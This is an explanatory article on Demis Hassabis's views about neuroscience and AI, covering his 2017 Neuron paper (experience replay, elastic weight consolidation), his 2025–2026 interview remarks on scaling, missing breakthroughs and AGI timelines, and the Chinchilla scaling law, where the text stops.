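# Demis Hassabis on neuroscience, scaling and the breakthroughs still needed for AGI

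## What Hassabis argued in 2017: AI should take ideas from the brain

Demis Hassabis is a British neuroscientist and AI researcher who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010. He led the laboratory, later renamed Google DeepMind, until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis defines as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the highest creativity. In 2017 he and three DeepMind colleagues argued in the journal *Neuron* that ideas from brain science would become "increasingly indispensable" in pursuing that goal. Large language models came soon after, and much of their progress came from making them bigger. Hassabis has since said that researchers must push the scaling of current systems to the maximum, and that at most one or two further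 breakthroughs may be needed. How much his view has changed depends on what he claimed in 2017, which was more careful than the phrase "increasingly indispensable" suggests.

Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and research on the hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain. Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*, a scholarly academy's page on him, lists a doctorate at University College London from 2005 to 2009, under Eleanor Maguire, on the neural mechanisms behind imagination and memory. Patients with damage to both hippocampi lose their memory of past events, and researchers reported that such patients also struggle to imagine fictitious or future scenes. The journal *Science* put Hassabis's work on the subject among its top ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to LCFI's *Demis Hassabis*, a profile from a British research centre on the future of intelligence. But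 Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, discussed a patient who had lost half the volume of both hippocampi and could still imagine normally. Hassabis still held on to the idea that remembering, imagining and planning share mechanisms, and it recurs throughout the 2017 paper.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and actions that lead to reward become more likely. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write and reason. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a 2017 design from Google researchers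 that lets each word in a passage draw directly on other words, however far away. Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters (mostly weights), more data and more computing power. Hassabis also counts improvements to existing methods as scaling. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data.

### The argument

Hassabis had made a shorter version of this case five years earlier, when *Nature* marked Alan Turing's centenary by asking four people whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. Their answers, published as *Avoid the cerebral blind alley* (Brooks, Hassabis and two others, 2012), differed. Hassabis complained that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a source of algorithms. His example was grounding, the connection between words or symbols and the things in the world they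 stand for. He argued that if scientists knew how the brain forms concepts from perception, engineers could tie the symbols in an artificial language system to sensory reality. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that modelling brains and computers on each other had led everyone to a dead end. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist and co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, came closest to predicting a different route for AI. He wrote that the brain gets by on few examples and slow signals, but a computer has practically unlimited memory and great speed, so it is better suited to using vast collections of examples and brute-force search. He still granted that knowing the brain's algorithms would help AI a great deal.

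Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues made the full argument in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2017. They began by arguing that there are a vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine and probably very few of them work, so a blind search is likely to fail. The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so they reasoned that it makes sense to study closely how the brain works.

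"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" describes two uses for neuroscience. Neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and architectures, and it can validate algorithms that engineers already have. If a method is also found in the brain, that is strong support for including it in a general system, which can help a laboratory decide where to spend its effort. For example, if an algorithm performs poorly in a machine but is central to the brain, then according to the paper engineers should redouble their work on it rather than give up.

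The 2017 paper's best example of ideas passing both ways between neuroscience and AI is temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program updates each prediction of reward using the next one, without waiting for the final outcome. Its inventors drew on experiments in animal conditioning. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern that closely resembles the algorithm's error signal.

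The weak point is the premise that working designs are sparse, which the paper calls "likely" without giving an estimate. The brain's existence shows that one design works, but not how many others do. If working designs turned out to be common among large networks with enough data, knowing how the brain works would be much less useful.

Hassabis and his co-authors wanted to borrow the brain's goals and procedures rather than copy it in full. They relied on a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full account of a complex biological system covers its goal (the computational level), the procedure that achieves the goal (the algorithmic level) and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure (the implementation level). In the case of memory, the goal might be to learn something new without losing what is already there, and the procedure might be to rehearse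 old and new experiences together. An engineer can write both into ordinary software without simulating synapses. Their approach differed from that of the Blue Brain Project, which tried to reverse-engineer neural circuits in detail, and from that of the makers of brain-like chips. It also allowed for computers to work differently from brains.

### Experience replay

The paper's clearest example is DQN (deep Q-network), a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari 2600 games from the screen pixels and the score. One of its key methods was experience replay, in which the program stored past experiences and trained on them again later.

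The corresponding brain theory is complementary learning systems, which Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland updated in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need* (2016). On this theory, mammals need two ways of learning because either one would fail alone. The neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, must build up general knowledge slowly, because each experience is a single sample of the world and the right strength for one connection depends on all the others. But an animal that narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole cannot wait for several more encounters before it learns to avoid the place. If its neocortex made large changes at once to take in the episode, they could damage what it already knew about less dangerous animals. This damage, called catastrophic forgetting, is a serious problem for artificial networks. The theory is that the hippocampus records the episode at once, in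 a pattern of activity distinct from those for similar episodes. It later replays the episode to the neocortex, mixed in with other experiences, and the neocortex learns from it gradually.

Studies of rats provide good evidence that replay happens. When a rat runs through a maze, its "place cells" fire in sequence, each at its own location. While the rat rests, the sequence runs again about twenty times faster. When experimenters disrupt the bursts of activity that carry this replay, the rat's memories consolidate poorly.

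DQN's version is simple enough to describe in full. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the program record four things at every step: the state of the game, the action it took, the reward, and the state that followed. The memory held the latest million frames. To train, the program drew 32 of these records at random and compared the network's estimate of what each action was worth with a target:

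target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward received, and Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate of the value of taking action a′ in the next state s′. The program multiplies the largest such estimate by γ, a number just under 1, because later rewards count for less. If the game ended at that step, the target is r alone. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target.

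The network draws records at random because successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and learning from them in sequence is inefficient. Random sampling also prevents a feedback loop. If the network currently favours moving left, its new experience will come mostly from the left of the screen, and if it trained only on that, it could get stuck there. The network can also reuse each record many times.

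The 2013 program beat all previous methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that a later version beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 games, and that it performed far worse when the team switched replay off. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a refinement that replays some memories more often than others, instead of drawing on all of them equally. It did better than plain replay on 41 of 49 games.

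Replay works, and the brain does something like it, but it is less clear whether the engineers got it from the brain. In the *Neuron* paper, Hassabis and his colleagues wrote that theories of the brain's memory systems "directly inspired" experience replay. But in 2013 Mnih and colleagues credited the technique to a report by Long-Ji Lin on reinforcement learning for robots, defended it on statistical grounds and did not mention the brain. Lin's idea dates from 1992, three years before the founding paper of complementary learning systems theory, though that theory has older roots in Marr's work. Hassabis, who did not co-write the 2013 paper, may well have had the hippocampus in mind when his laboratory took up replay, but the algorithm already existed. Replay is therefore better evidence that neuroscience can confirm an engineer's method than that it can supply one.

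### Elastic weight consolidation

A drawback of replay is that the store of old experiences must grow with the number of tasks a network learns in sequence. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, including Hassabis, looked for a way to protect old skills without keeping all the old data. The influence of biology is more plausible here. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen, and the tiny spines on its neurons that carry those synapses swell. The spines stay enlarged for months while the mouse learns other things. If experimenters erase them, the mouse loses the skill. The brain seems to protect knowledge by making particular synapses hard to change.

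Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same to the weights of a network. Suppose the network has learned task A and now starts on task B. Instead of minimising its error on B alone, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᴬᵢ)²

The symbol θ stands for all the weights, and θᵢ for weight i. L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss, or error, on task B. The rest is a penalty, summed over the weights. θᴬᵢ is the value that weight i had at the end of task A, so the squared bracket grows as the weight moves away from its old value. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how much that weight mattered to task A, based on how sharply A's error rises near the solution when the weight moves. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more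 important weights.

A toy network with two weights shows why the stiffness has to differ. Suppose training on task A left both weights at 1, and A depends heavily on the first weight (F₁ = 10) but hardly at all on the second (F₂ = 0.1). Task B needs only that the weights add up to 4, so let L_B = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)², and set λ = 1. Many pairs of weights would solve B. Plain training moves both weights to 2, which ruins task A. Equal springs with the average stiffness, 5.05, hold both weights back so much that the network barely learns B. EWC leaves the first weight almost unchanged and moves mainly the second.

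| Method | θ₁ | θ₂ | Error on B | Rise in error on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| No penalty | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Equal springs | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| EWC | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Real networks have far more weights than any one task needs, so a solution to B often lies close to the solution to A. The penalty also has a justification that doesn't depend on evidence from mice. By Bayes' rule, what the network learned from A can serve as the starting belief for B, and the penalty approximates that belief.

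Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on images of handwritten digits, creating each new task by rearranging the pixels of every image according to a new fixed pattern. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks, and constraining all its weights equally kept it from learning new ones. With EWC, it learned a long series of tasks with only a modest increase in error, while earlier techniques had handled about two tasks.

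They then trained a single DQN on ten Atari games in sequence and scored it out of ten, with one point for each game at human level. The total stayed below one without EWC, while the agent with EWC learned several games but fell short of what ten separate networks would have scored. A separate replay store and a small set of parameters for each game also helped the agent, as did a module that recognised which game it was playing. When the team added noise to weights that EWC rated as irrelevant, the agent played worse, which suggests that EWC underestimates how much those weights matter.

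Given these results, the *Neuron* paper's statement that EWC lets such networks "support continual learning at large scale" was somewhat overstated. Later work supports the method within narrower limits. A review, *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), called it promising but said its wider applicability was unresolved. Loke, Quadri and colleagues repeated the digit experiments in a 2025 paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They again found much less forgetting, though the networks learned new tasks slightly less well.

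### What was still missing

In 2017 Hassabis and his co-authors saw several gaps between machines and people, and they expected neuroscience to help with each.

Infants already have some notion of space, number and solid objects, but most AI systems in 2017 lacked this intuitive grasp of the physical world. People also learn from less data. A person who sees an unfamiliar handwritten character once can pick out new examples of it, while standard networks needed far more examples. People can also transfer what they know, so someone who can drive one car can usually drive an unfamiliar one. "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" acknowledged that how the brain does this was unknown and asked neuroscientists to work on it. One lead was the "grid cells" that mammals use to map the space around them. A brain-imaging study had found signs of a similar code when people sorted abstract concepts,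 though the paper cautioned that the claim needed much more support.

"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" gives the most space to imagination and planning, where it draws on Hassabis's doctoral research. DQN mostly reacts. It learns which action suits which screen but has no model of what will happen next, so it needs a great deal of experience and adapts poorly when the value of an outcome changes. People imagine possible futures using an internal model of the world that they have learned from experience. Hassabis and his co-authors wanted machines to learn such models too, without researchers building the knowledge in by hand. They also wanted machines to plan on several timescales at once, from the final goal down to the next step. They wrote that perhaps the hardest challenge for AI research is to build an agent that plans in this way, is truly creative and can solve problems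 that defeat people. They did not include language among the gaps they identified in AI.

In the 2017 paper, Hassabis and his co-authors called continual learning, the ability to learn new things without losing the old, a significant challenge for AI. Yet they discussed it under the field's present achievements, with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as the answer. Memory remained an unsolved problem, and Hassabis was still talking about it, and about the brain, in 2026.

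The paper's claims for neuroscience are more modest than its headline suggests. It describes biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement", and says that for an engineer, all that ultimately matters is what works. Hassabis and his co-authors conceded that neuroscience had rarely given AI a complete solution to copy, and had usually raised good questions and provided "initial leads". This makes the thesis reasonable but also hard to refute, because almost any successful method has some precedent in the study of brains or behaviour. Someone who held the 2017 view could also adopt a method with no basis in biology, if it worked, without contradicting himself.

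The paper does not propose scaling as a route to AGI. Hassabis and his co-authors praised attention, which lets a network concentrate on part of its input, and pointed to its success in machine translation. The transformer, which relies on attention throughout, had appeared only the month before and plays no part in their argument. However, *AI and Neuroscience*, a shorter piece that Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) wrote for DeepMind's website that August, lists increased computer processing power among the accepted reasons for AI's recent progress, then turns to neuroscience, the reason they thought people overlooked.

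## What Hassabis has said since large language models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the largest technology companies began racing to build bigger language models. At a Wall Street Journal conference in May 2023, Hassabis said he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" and saw no reason for progress to slow (Fortune, 2023). That left open whether bigger models would be enough for AGI. By late 2025 he was urging the field to get as much as possible out of greater computing power. From December 2025 interviewers repeatedly asked him whether this would be enough, and his answers were similar but not identical.

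### The interviews

At the Axios AI+ Summit in San Francisco in December 2025, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "we must push" the scaling of current systems "to the maximum". He argued that scaling would be at least "a key component" of the final AGI system and "could be the entirety" of it, according to Business Insider's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI scaling 'must be pushed'*. He also suspected that AGI would need "one or two" other breakthroughs. By a breakthrough he means an idea as important as the transformer or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

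His advice to build large models holds whether they are the whole of AGI or only part of it, because someone would have to build them either way. But the argument does not account for limited resources, since chips and researchers used for a bigger model are not available to search for a missing idea.

On 16 December, Hassabis appeared on Google DeepMind's own podcast, in *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis* (2025). The host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, asked why scaling had not hit the wall that many people had predicted a year earlier. He answered that people tend to expect either exponential returns or none, when there is a lot of room in between. He said that new models no longer doubled their predecessors' scores on every benchmark, as they might have a few years before, but that Gemini 3, the latest version of Google's main AI model, was still enough of an improvement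 to justify the investment. "50% of our effort is on scaling, 50% of it is on innovation," he said of his laboratory, and he was betting that AGI would need both.

A month later, Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos for *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* and asked whether all the tricks engineers had added to language models pointed to a limit in the models themselves. Hassabis replied that it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough for AGI or whether one or two big innovations were needed. "If you were to push me, I would be in the latter camp," he said. Either way, he was sure that foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) would be a key component of AGI.

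He gave a looser estimate to Bloomberg's Emily Chang at the same forum. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a written account of that interview, he thought it 50/50 whether transformers alone would be enough. He could imagine needing one or two breakthroughs, "maybe a small handful, less than five". His usual figure of "one or two" is therefore not a firm upper limit.

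In April 2026 Hassabis twice gave odds on whether AGI still needed a breakthrough. On 7 April he told Harry Stebbings, host of the podcast *20VC*, that there might be "a 50/50 chance" that something was missing. He said the returns from scaling were still very substantial, though smaller than at the start. In January he had told Kantrowitz that known techniques had plenty of headroom. He now added that it was getting harder to draw the same gains from the same ideas, so laboratories able to invent new algorithms would gain an advantage over the next few years.

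On 29 April the start-up investor Y Combinator released its own interview with Hassabis, *How to Build the Future* (2026). He said that existing techniques might scale to AGI with some incremental innovation, or that one or two big ideas might still be needed. "I don't think it's more than one or two," he said, and he put the odds that any were needed at "about 50-50".

Hassabis's estimates show no clear trend, although he leaned towards breakthroughs in the winter and gave even odds in the spring. He had already given Bloomberg even odds in January, at the same forum where he told Kantrowitz which camp he was in. These are spoken estimates, and a shift of ten or twenty percentage points between them probably means little.

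### Three different claims about "half"

Secondary accounts have blurred three claims that all involve a half, and they have different implications.

The even split of effort that Hassabis described on the December podcast is a hedge, and so is weak evidence of how likely he thinks it is that a breakthrough will be necessary. Google DeepMind could reasonably divide its work evenly even if he put the chance at 80%, because bigger models bring in revenue in the meantime. It could also do so if he put the chance at only 20%, because a company that missed a decisive idea might never catch up. Hassabis also offered the split as a rough guide, and did not specify whether he was counting people, chips or money.

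Taken literally, the even odds Hassabis gave in April mean a 50% chance that no big idea is missing and a 50% chance that one or two are. The expected number of missing ideas is then between ½ × 1 = 0.5 and ½ × 2 = 1. Someone who holds this view should be equally unsurprised whether or not scaling turns out to be enough.

In *Demis Hassabis on AGI*, a post on a website for software developers, 정상록 quotes Hassabis as saying on *20VC* that "Scaling gets us 50% of the way to AGI", with the rest requiring breakthroughs on the level of the transformer. The transcript of the interview doesn't contain that sentence or anything equivalent. The quote also contradicts the interview, in which Hassabis gave even odds that no breakthrough was needed. If scaling could go only halfway, at least one would certainly be needed.

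The most likely explanation is a mix-up with the December podcast, which is also the source of the equal division of effort that 정상록 attributes to *20VC*. A few minutes before describing that division, Hassabis told Fry that "maybe we're only 50% of the way there", but he was talking about the much narrower question of whether models use their extra thinking time reliably, for instance to check their own answers.

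### What he thinks is missing

Continual learning comes up in every one of the longer interviews. A language model's weights stop changing when its developers finish training it. The model can look something up or read a user's files, but doing so doesn't change its weights. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google's new personalisation feature was a first small step, and that ideally a system would change the model over time, a technique that "has not been cracked yet". DeepMind had come closest with game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which learned from scratch, but games are much simpler than the real world. In the Y Combinator interview he connected the gap to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. He argued that agents can help with parts of a job but don't adapt well to the particular setting they are used in, so people can't yet leave them to finish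 the whole job.

Hassabis compares a model's context window, the material it can take in at one time, to human working memory. People can hold about seven digits in mind, while models can hold a million or more tokens, the fragments into which they divide text and other data. But engineers put everything into the window, including things that are unimportant or wrong. A million tokens can hold only about 20 minutes of live video if it is recorded naively, too little for an assistant that should understand the last two months of a person's life. Even with unlimited storage, a model would still have to find the item that matters for the decision at hand, and that search takes computation.

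Hassabis still reasons from the hippocampus here, as he did in 2017. He told Y Combinator that the brain takes in new knowledge gracefully through replay, especially during REM sleep. On *20VC* he described the same process as consolidation and suggested that "perhaps we need something like that" in AI. Speaking to Kantrowitz, he recommended storing only what is important, because "that's what the brain does". Neuroscience gives him a lead rather than a finished algorithm, which is the role the 2017 paper described for it.

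Hassabis's account of where replay came from has become simpler over time. He told Y Combinator that DQN, the Atari-playing program, borrowed replay from neuroscience and "replayed successful trajectories" many times. But the 2013 version also replayed failures, and its designers credited robotics research for the idea.

He also wants better long-term reasoning and planning. He pointed out to Kantrowitz that people spend four years on a degree to have a better job in ten, while current systems make short plans on a single timescale. He expects world models, which are learned models of how an environment behaves, to help. A robot could use one to imagine many possible courses of action before choosing. On the December podcast he explained the gap by comparing language models with AlphaGo, which combined a network trained on human games with a search that used the network's output to look for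 the best move. He said language models have the equivalent of the network, since they are trained on most of what people put on the internet. Their equivalent of the search is the "thinking" they do before answering, which he said was still at an early stage and not reliable.

Consistency is the last of the items Hassabis regularly lists. He calls current systems "jagged intelligences" because they can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then make an elementary error when a question is worded differently. Some of these faults have simple causes, such as when a model miscounts the letters in a word because it receives the word in fragments rather than as individual letters. Others seem to him to go deeper. He likes to play chess against Gemini and read its reasoning as it plays. He told Y Combinator that it will sometimes consider a move, recognise it as a blunder,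 fail to find anything better and play it anyway. He suspects that the model lacks some form of introspection. As a result of such inconsistency, he told Bloomberg, an agent that handles 95% of a task well still needs a person to watch over it.

At times he also names creativity as a missing ability. AlphaGo found a move against Lee that no expert expected, but Hassabis wants a system that could invent a game as good as Go from a short description of the qualities it should have. In a conversation with Y Combinator in April, he said he thought no system could do this. He conceded, though, that someone creative enough might manage it with existing tools, in which case only skill in using them would be missing.

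### Where scaling ends and a breakthrough begins

This list has at least five items, yet Hassabis usually expects AGI to need one or two breakthroughs at most. Both could be true if a single idea would fix several faults, as replay during something like sleep might help with both continual learning and memory, or if ordinary improvements will fix most of them. He has not said which he has in mind. In January he named long-term reasoning among the things that the big breakthroughs would address, but in April, after describing Gemini's chess, he thought that "one or two tweaks" might be enough to fix gaps of that kind.

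Hassabis counts some innovation as scaling, which makes it hard to tell scaling from a breakthrough. After telling Kantrowitz that Google DeepMind was scaling up the current paradigm with full force, he added, "when I say scaling up, that also involves innovation." He described blue-sky work on new architectures as a separate effort, but many advances could fit either category. If a laboratory kept the transformer, added a nightly routine in which the model retrained on selected memories, and found that it now learned continually, Hassabis could describe this as existing techniques scaling with some innovation, or as one of the missing big ideas.

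The line between scaling and breakthroughs also moves with time. In January he counted "thinking" among the techniques researchers already knew and could keep improving, although he traces it back to AlphaGo, which he ranks among the breakthroughs. Once an idea works and everyone uses it, improving it counts as scaling. It may therefore be hard to tell, even after AGI is built, whether his even odds were good ones. It would help if he named in advance a result he would accept as a breakthrough in, say, continual learning.

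Hassabis has said repeatedly that foundation models will be part of the final AGI system. That claim would be plainly wrong if AGI arrived without them.

### His disagreements with LeCun and Sutskever

That claim separates him from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who in late 2025 was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company. LeCun told an audience in Singapore in April 2025 that "most interesting problems scale extremely badly" and that nobody could simply assume that more data and computing power would produce smarter AI. Business Insider reported that his company would build world models as an alternative to language models. He wanted systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason, and plan complex sequences of actions.

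Most of that list is consistent with Hassabis's own views. But he rejects what he describes as LeCun's view that large language models are a dead end, calling it "clearly wrong" in the Bloomberg interview. He replied more fully on *20VC*, saying that foundation models had already achieved impressive things and were still improving with scale, so he expected researchers to build on them rather than replace them. He gave Google DeepMind's world models as an example. One of them, Genie, generates interactive environments and is built on Gemini.

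The success of large language models so far is good evidence that they are useful, but weaker evidence about what the final system will contain, because a method can keep improving and still level off short of the goal. LeCun's remark about scaling is a generalisation, and it does not show that memory or planning in particular will fail to improve with scale. Genie suggests that Hassabis and LeCun may differ more in their rhetoric than in their engineering. If a future system planned with a world model and used a language model to communicate and supply general knowledge, both could reasonably claim to have been right.

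Hassabis's dispute with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is mostly about history. Sutskever had argued that AI was entering a new age of research after several years in which laboratories had mainly scaled up existing methods. According to Stellar Moments, Hassabis answered that "we never left the age of research". Both men think new ideas matter, but Hassabis maintains that scaling itself involves constant innovation, which would mean there was never a separate age of scaling.

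### Speaking for Google

Hassabis gave all these interviews while running a laboratory that competes with OpenAI and others, and his view that AGI needs both scaling and new breakthroughs suits its interests well. Google has its own chips and data centres, which help it scale, and a large research staff, which helps it make breakthroughs. He would therefore have reason to say that AGI needs both, whether or not he believed it. On *20VC* he credited Google and DeepMind with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry, and said that he would back them to make any that were still missing.

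Hassabis notices such motives in other people. When Kantrowitz told him that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted the field to move on from AGI to superintelligence, Hassabis objected to turning AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain". He also wondered why a company that thought AGI was close would bother with advertising, since "actions speak louder than words". His own words should be compared with his actions too. His interviews are good evidence of what he will defend in public and whether his position changes from month to month, but they can't show how his laboratory spends its money or what odds he would give in private.

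Hassabis's statements that go against his commercial interests deserve more weight. He volunteered that returns from scaling were diminishing, that Gemini plays chess badly, and that AI was "a bit overhyped" in the short term, none of which helps to sell Gemini. His attachment to the brain as a model for AI also looks sincere, since customers have little reason to care whether a memory system resembles the hippocampus.

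### From ten years to three

His forecasts for AGI are easier to compare than his views on breakthroughs because they include numbers. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces them back to December 2025. McDowell (2026) published a conversation at Stanford from May 2026. The latest forecast comes from a Wall Street Journal profile in October, which Kanchwala (2026) summarised in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

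| Date | Occasion | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Axios (24matins) | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos (Kantrowitz) | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| January 2026 | Davos, Bloomberg (Stellar Moments) | 50% chance by 2030 | – |
| 7 April 2026 | *20VC* | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| 29 April 2026 | Y Combinator | "2030 or something like this" | About 2030 |
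| May 2026 | Stanford (McDowell) | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal (Kanchwala) | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Between January and October, the far end of his range moved from 2036 to 2029, but his central guess moved much less. The two January forecasts do not fit together well, because a 50% chance by 2030 puts half the probability before a range that starts in 2031. He may have had a higher bar in mind with Kantrowitz, having just told him that AGI should also include physical skills such as an athlete's control of the body.

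On *20VC* he said his expectations had not really changed since 2010, when he and his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take about 20 years, which also points to 2030. So through the spring of 2026 he was mostly dropping the later dates, and only the October forecast brought the expected date forward, by a year or two. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the Journal. According to the profile, earlier in 2026 he had already shortened the window to three to five years, though Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different earlier figures.

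Progress in AI agents was part of the reason. At Stanford he said that agents and their use of tools had become genuinely useful that year. He also told the audience that society needed to hear how close AGI was because there was not long to prepare. 24matins reports that he acknowledged using a more urgent tone so that governments, economists and the public would take the prospect seriously. Because he meant his forecast partly as a warning, it may be biased towards an early date.

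By October he had moved from running Google DeepMind to chairing it. In reports of the profile, he neither repeats nor withdraws his estimate of one or two breakthroughs. But InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he still thought AGI would have to differ from current models by thinking consistently and proposing original ideas. He proposes checking originality with an "Einstein test", in which researchers train a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it can make the discovery itself. In InternetUA's version the cutoff is 1901 and the target is Einstein's 1905 papers, while Kanchwala gives a cutoff of 1911 and general relativity as the target.

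In the spring, when Hassabis thought AGI was about four years away, he listed consistency and originality among the capabilities AI still lacked. He may have shortened the forecast because he now expects scaling to produce them, or because he thinks the missing ideas are close.

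## The experimental results behind the change

Hassabis has described two results that contradicted something he used to believe. Language models learned concepts and real-world meaning from text, and video models learned from video alone how objects behave. DeepMind also had its own data on scaling, but it is harder to tell how much that data influenced him.

### The surprises he has described

In February 2024, Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, discussed scaling with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Scaling, superhuman AIs, AlphaZero atop LLMs, AlphaFold*. He called large models "almost unreasonably effective for what they are" and said they clearly had some form of concepts and abstractions. He said that five or more years earlier he would have expected this to need another algorithmic breakthrough, "maybe more like how the brain works". He still thought neat, explicit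 concepts would need one, but said the models seemed to learn concepts implicitly.

He had also changed his mind about grounding, which in 2012 had been his main example of what AI needed from neuroscience. He told Patel that language models had some grounding even though, until recently, they had learned from text alone. He suggested two reasons. One is that human raters, who live in the real world, may pass on some grounding when they score a model's answers during training. The other is that language may contain more grounding than linguists thought, and a system that can take in all of language may pick it up.

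Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, learned only by predicting text, without human raters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that it correctly answered 81.8% of the questions in PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge. This suggests that text alone can supply a good deal of grounding. But extra parameters and text were adding little, on this test at least. Three other models of very different sizes also scored between 81% and 82%, while a system trained on the same kind of question reached 90.1%.

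Hassabis talked about neuroscience mostly in the past tense. He said it had provided "directional clues" early in the current wave of AI and had inspired today's systems "at least in a soft way". For the future he named planning, world models and imagination. He also suggested that neuroscientists analyse large models much as they analyse brains with scans and recordings from single cells.

Even so, Hassabis told Patel that large models were necessary for AGI but probably not sufficient, and that about half of his laboratory's effort went into scaling and half into inventing new methods. He gave the same split almost two years later on Google DeepMind's podcast.

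Veo 3, Google's video generator, also surprised Hassabis, who discussed it in July 2025 in Fridman's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He had written physics engines for games early in his career and knew how laborious it was to program the behaviour of liquids and light. Veo had learned much of this from videos, including what happens when a hydraulic press squeezes a clear liquid. He said that five or ten years earlier he would have expected a system to need a robot body, or at least simulated actions, to understand that a glass pushed off a table may shatter. Some theories in neuroscience hold that an animal must act in the world to perceive it deeply. Hassabis found it "pretty surprising" that passive observation seemed to be enough.

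Hassabis claimed only that Veo could predict the next frames coherently, for about eight seconds, well enough to look right at a glance. He compared its grasp of physics to a child's intuition rather than a PhD student's equations. Looking right is a lenient test, because a model trained on many videos of falling glasses can generate a convincing fall without working out whether a particular glass would break on a particular carpet. A stricter test would show the model the start of a real event and compare its continuation with what happened. Because the training videos include people pushing, pouring and dropping things, Veo shows only that a system can learn from other people's actions without performing any itself, not that action doesn't matter.

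Intuitive physics was one of the gaps identified in the 2017 paper. Veo narrowed that gap by learning from a very large amount of video, without any new discovery about how infants learn.

### Chinchilla and the scaling law

The Chinchilla study gave DeepMind much more systematic evidence about scaling. Hassabis was not one of its authors, so it is evidence of what his laboratory knew rather than of why he changed his mind. Hoffmann and colleagues asked whether a fixed amount of computing power was better used to train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan had advised laboratories with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Most large models that followed were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

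After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 1.39 if the probability is 25% and 0.69 if it is 50%. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens.

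N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and its training data grow. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

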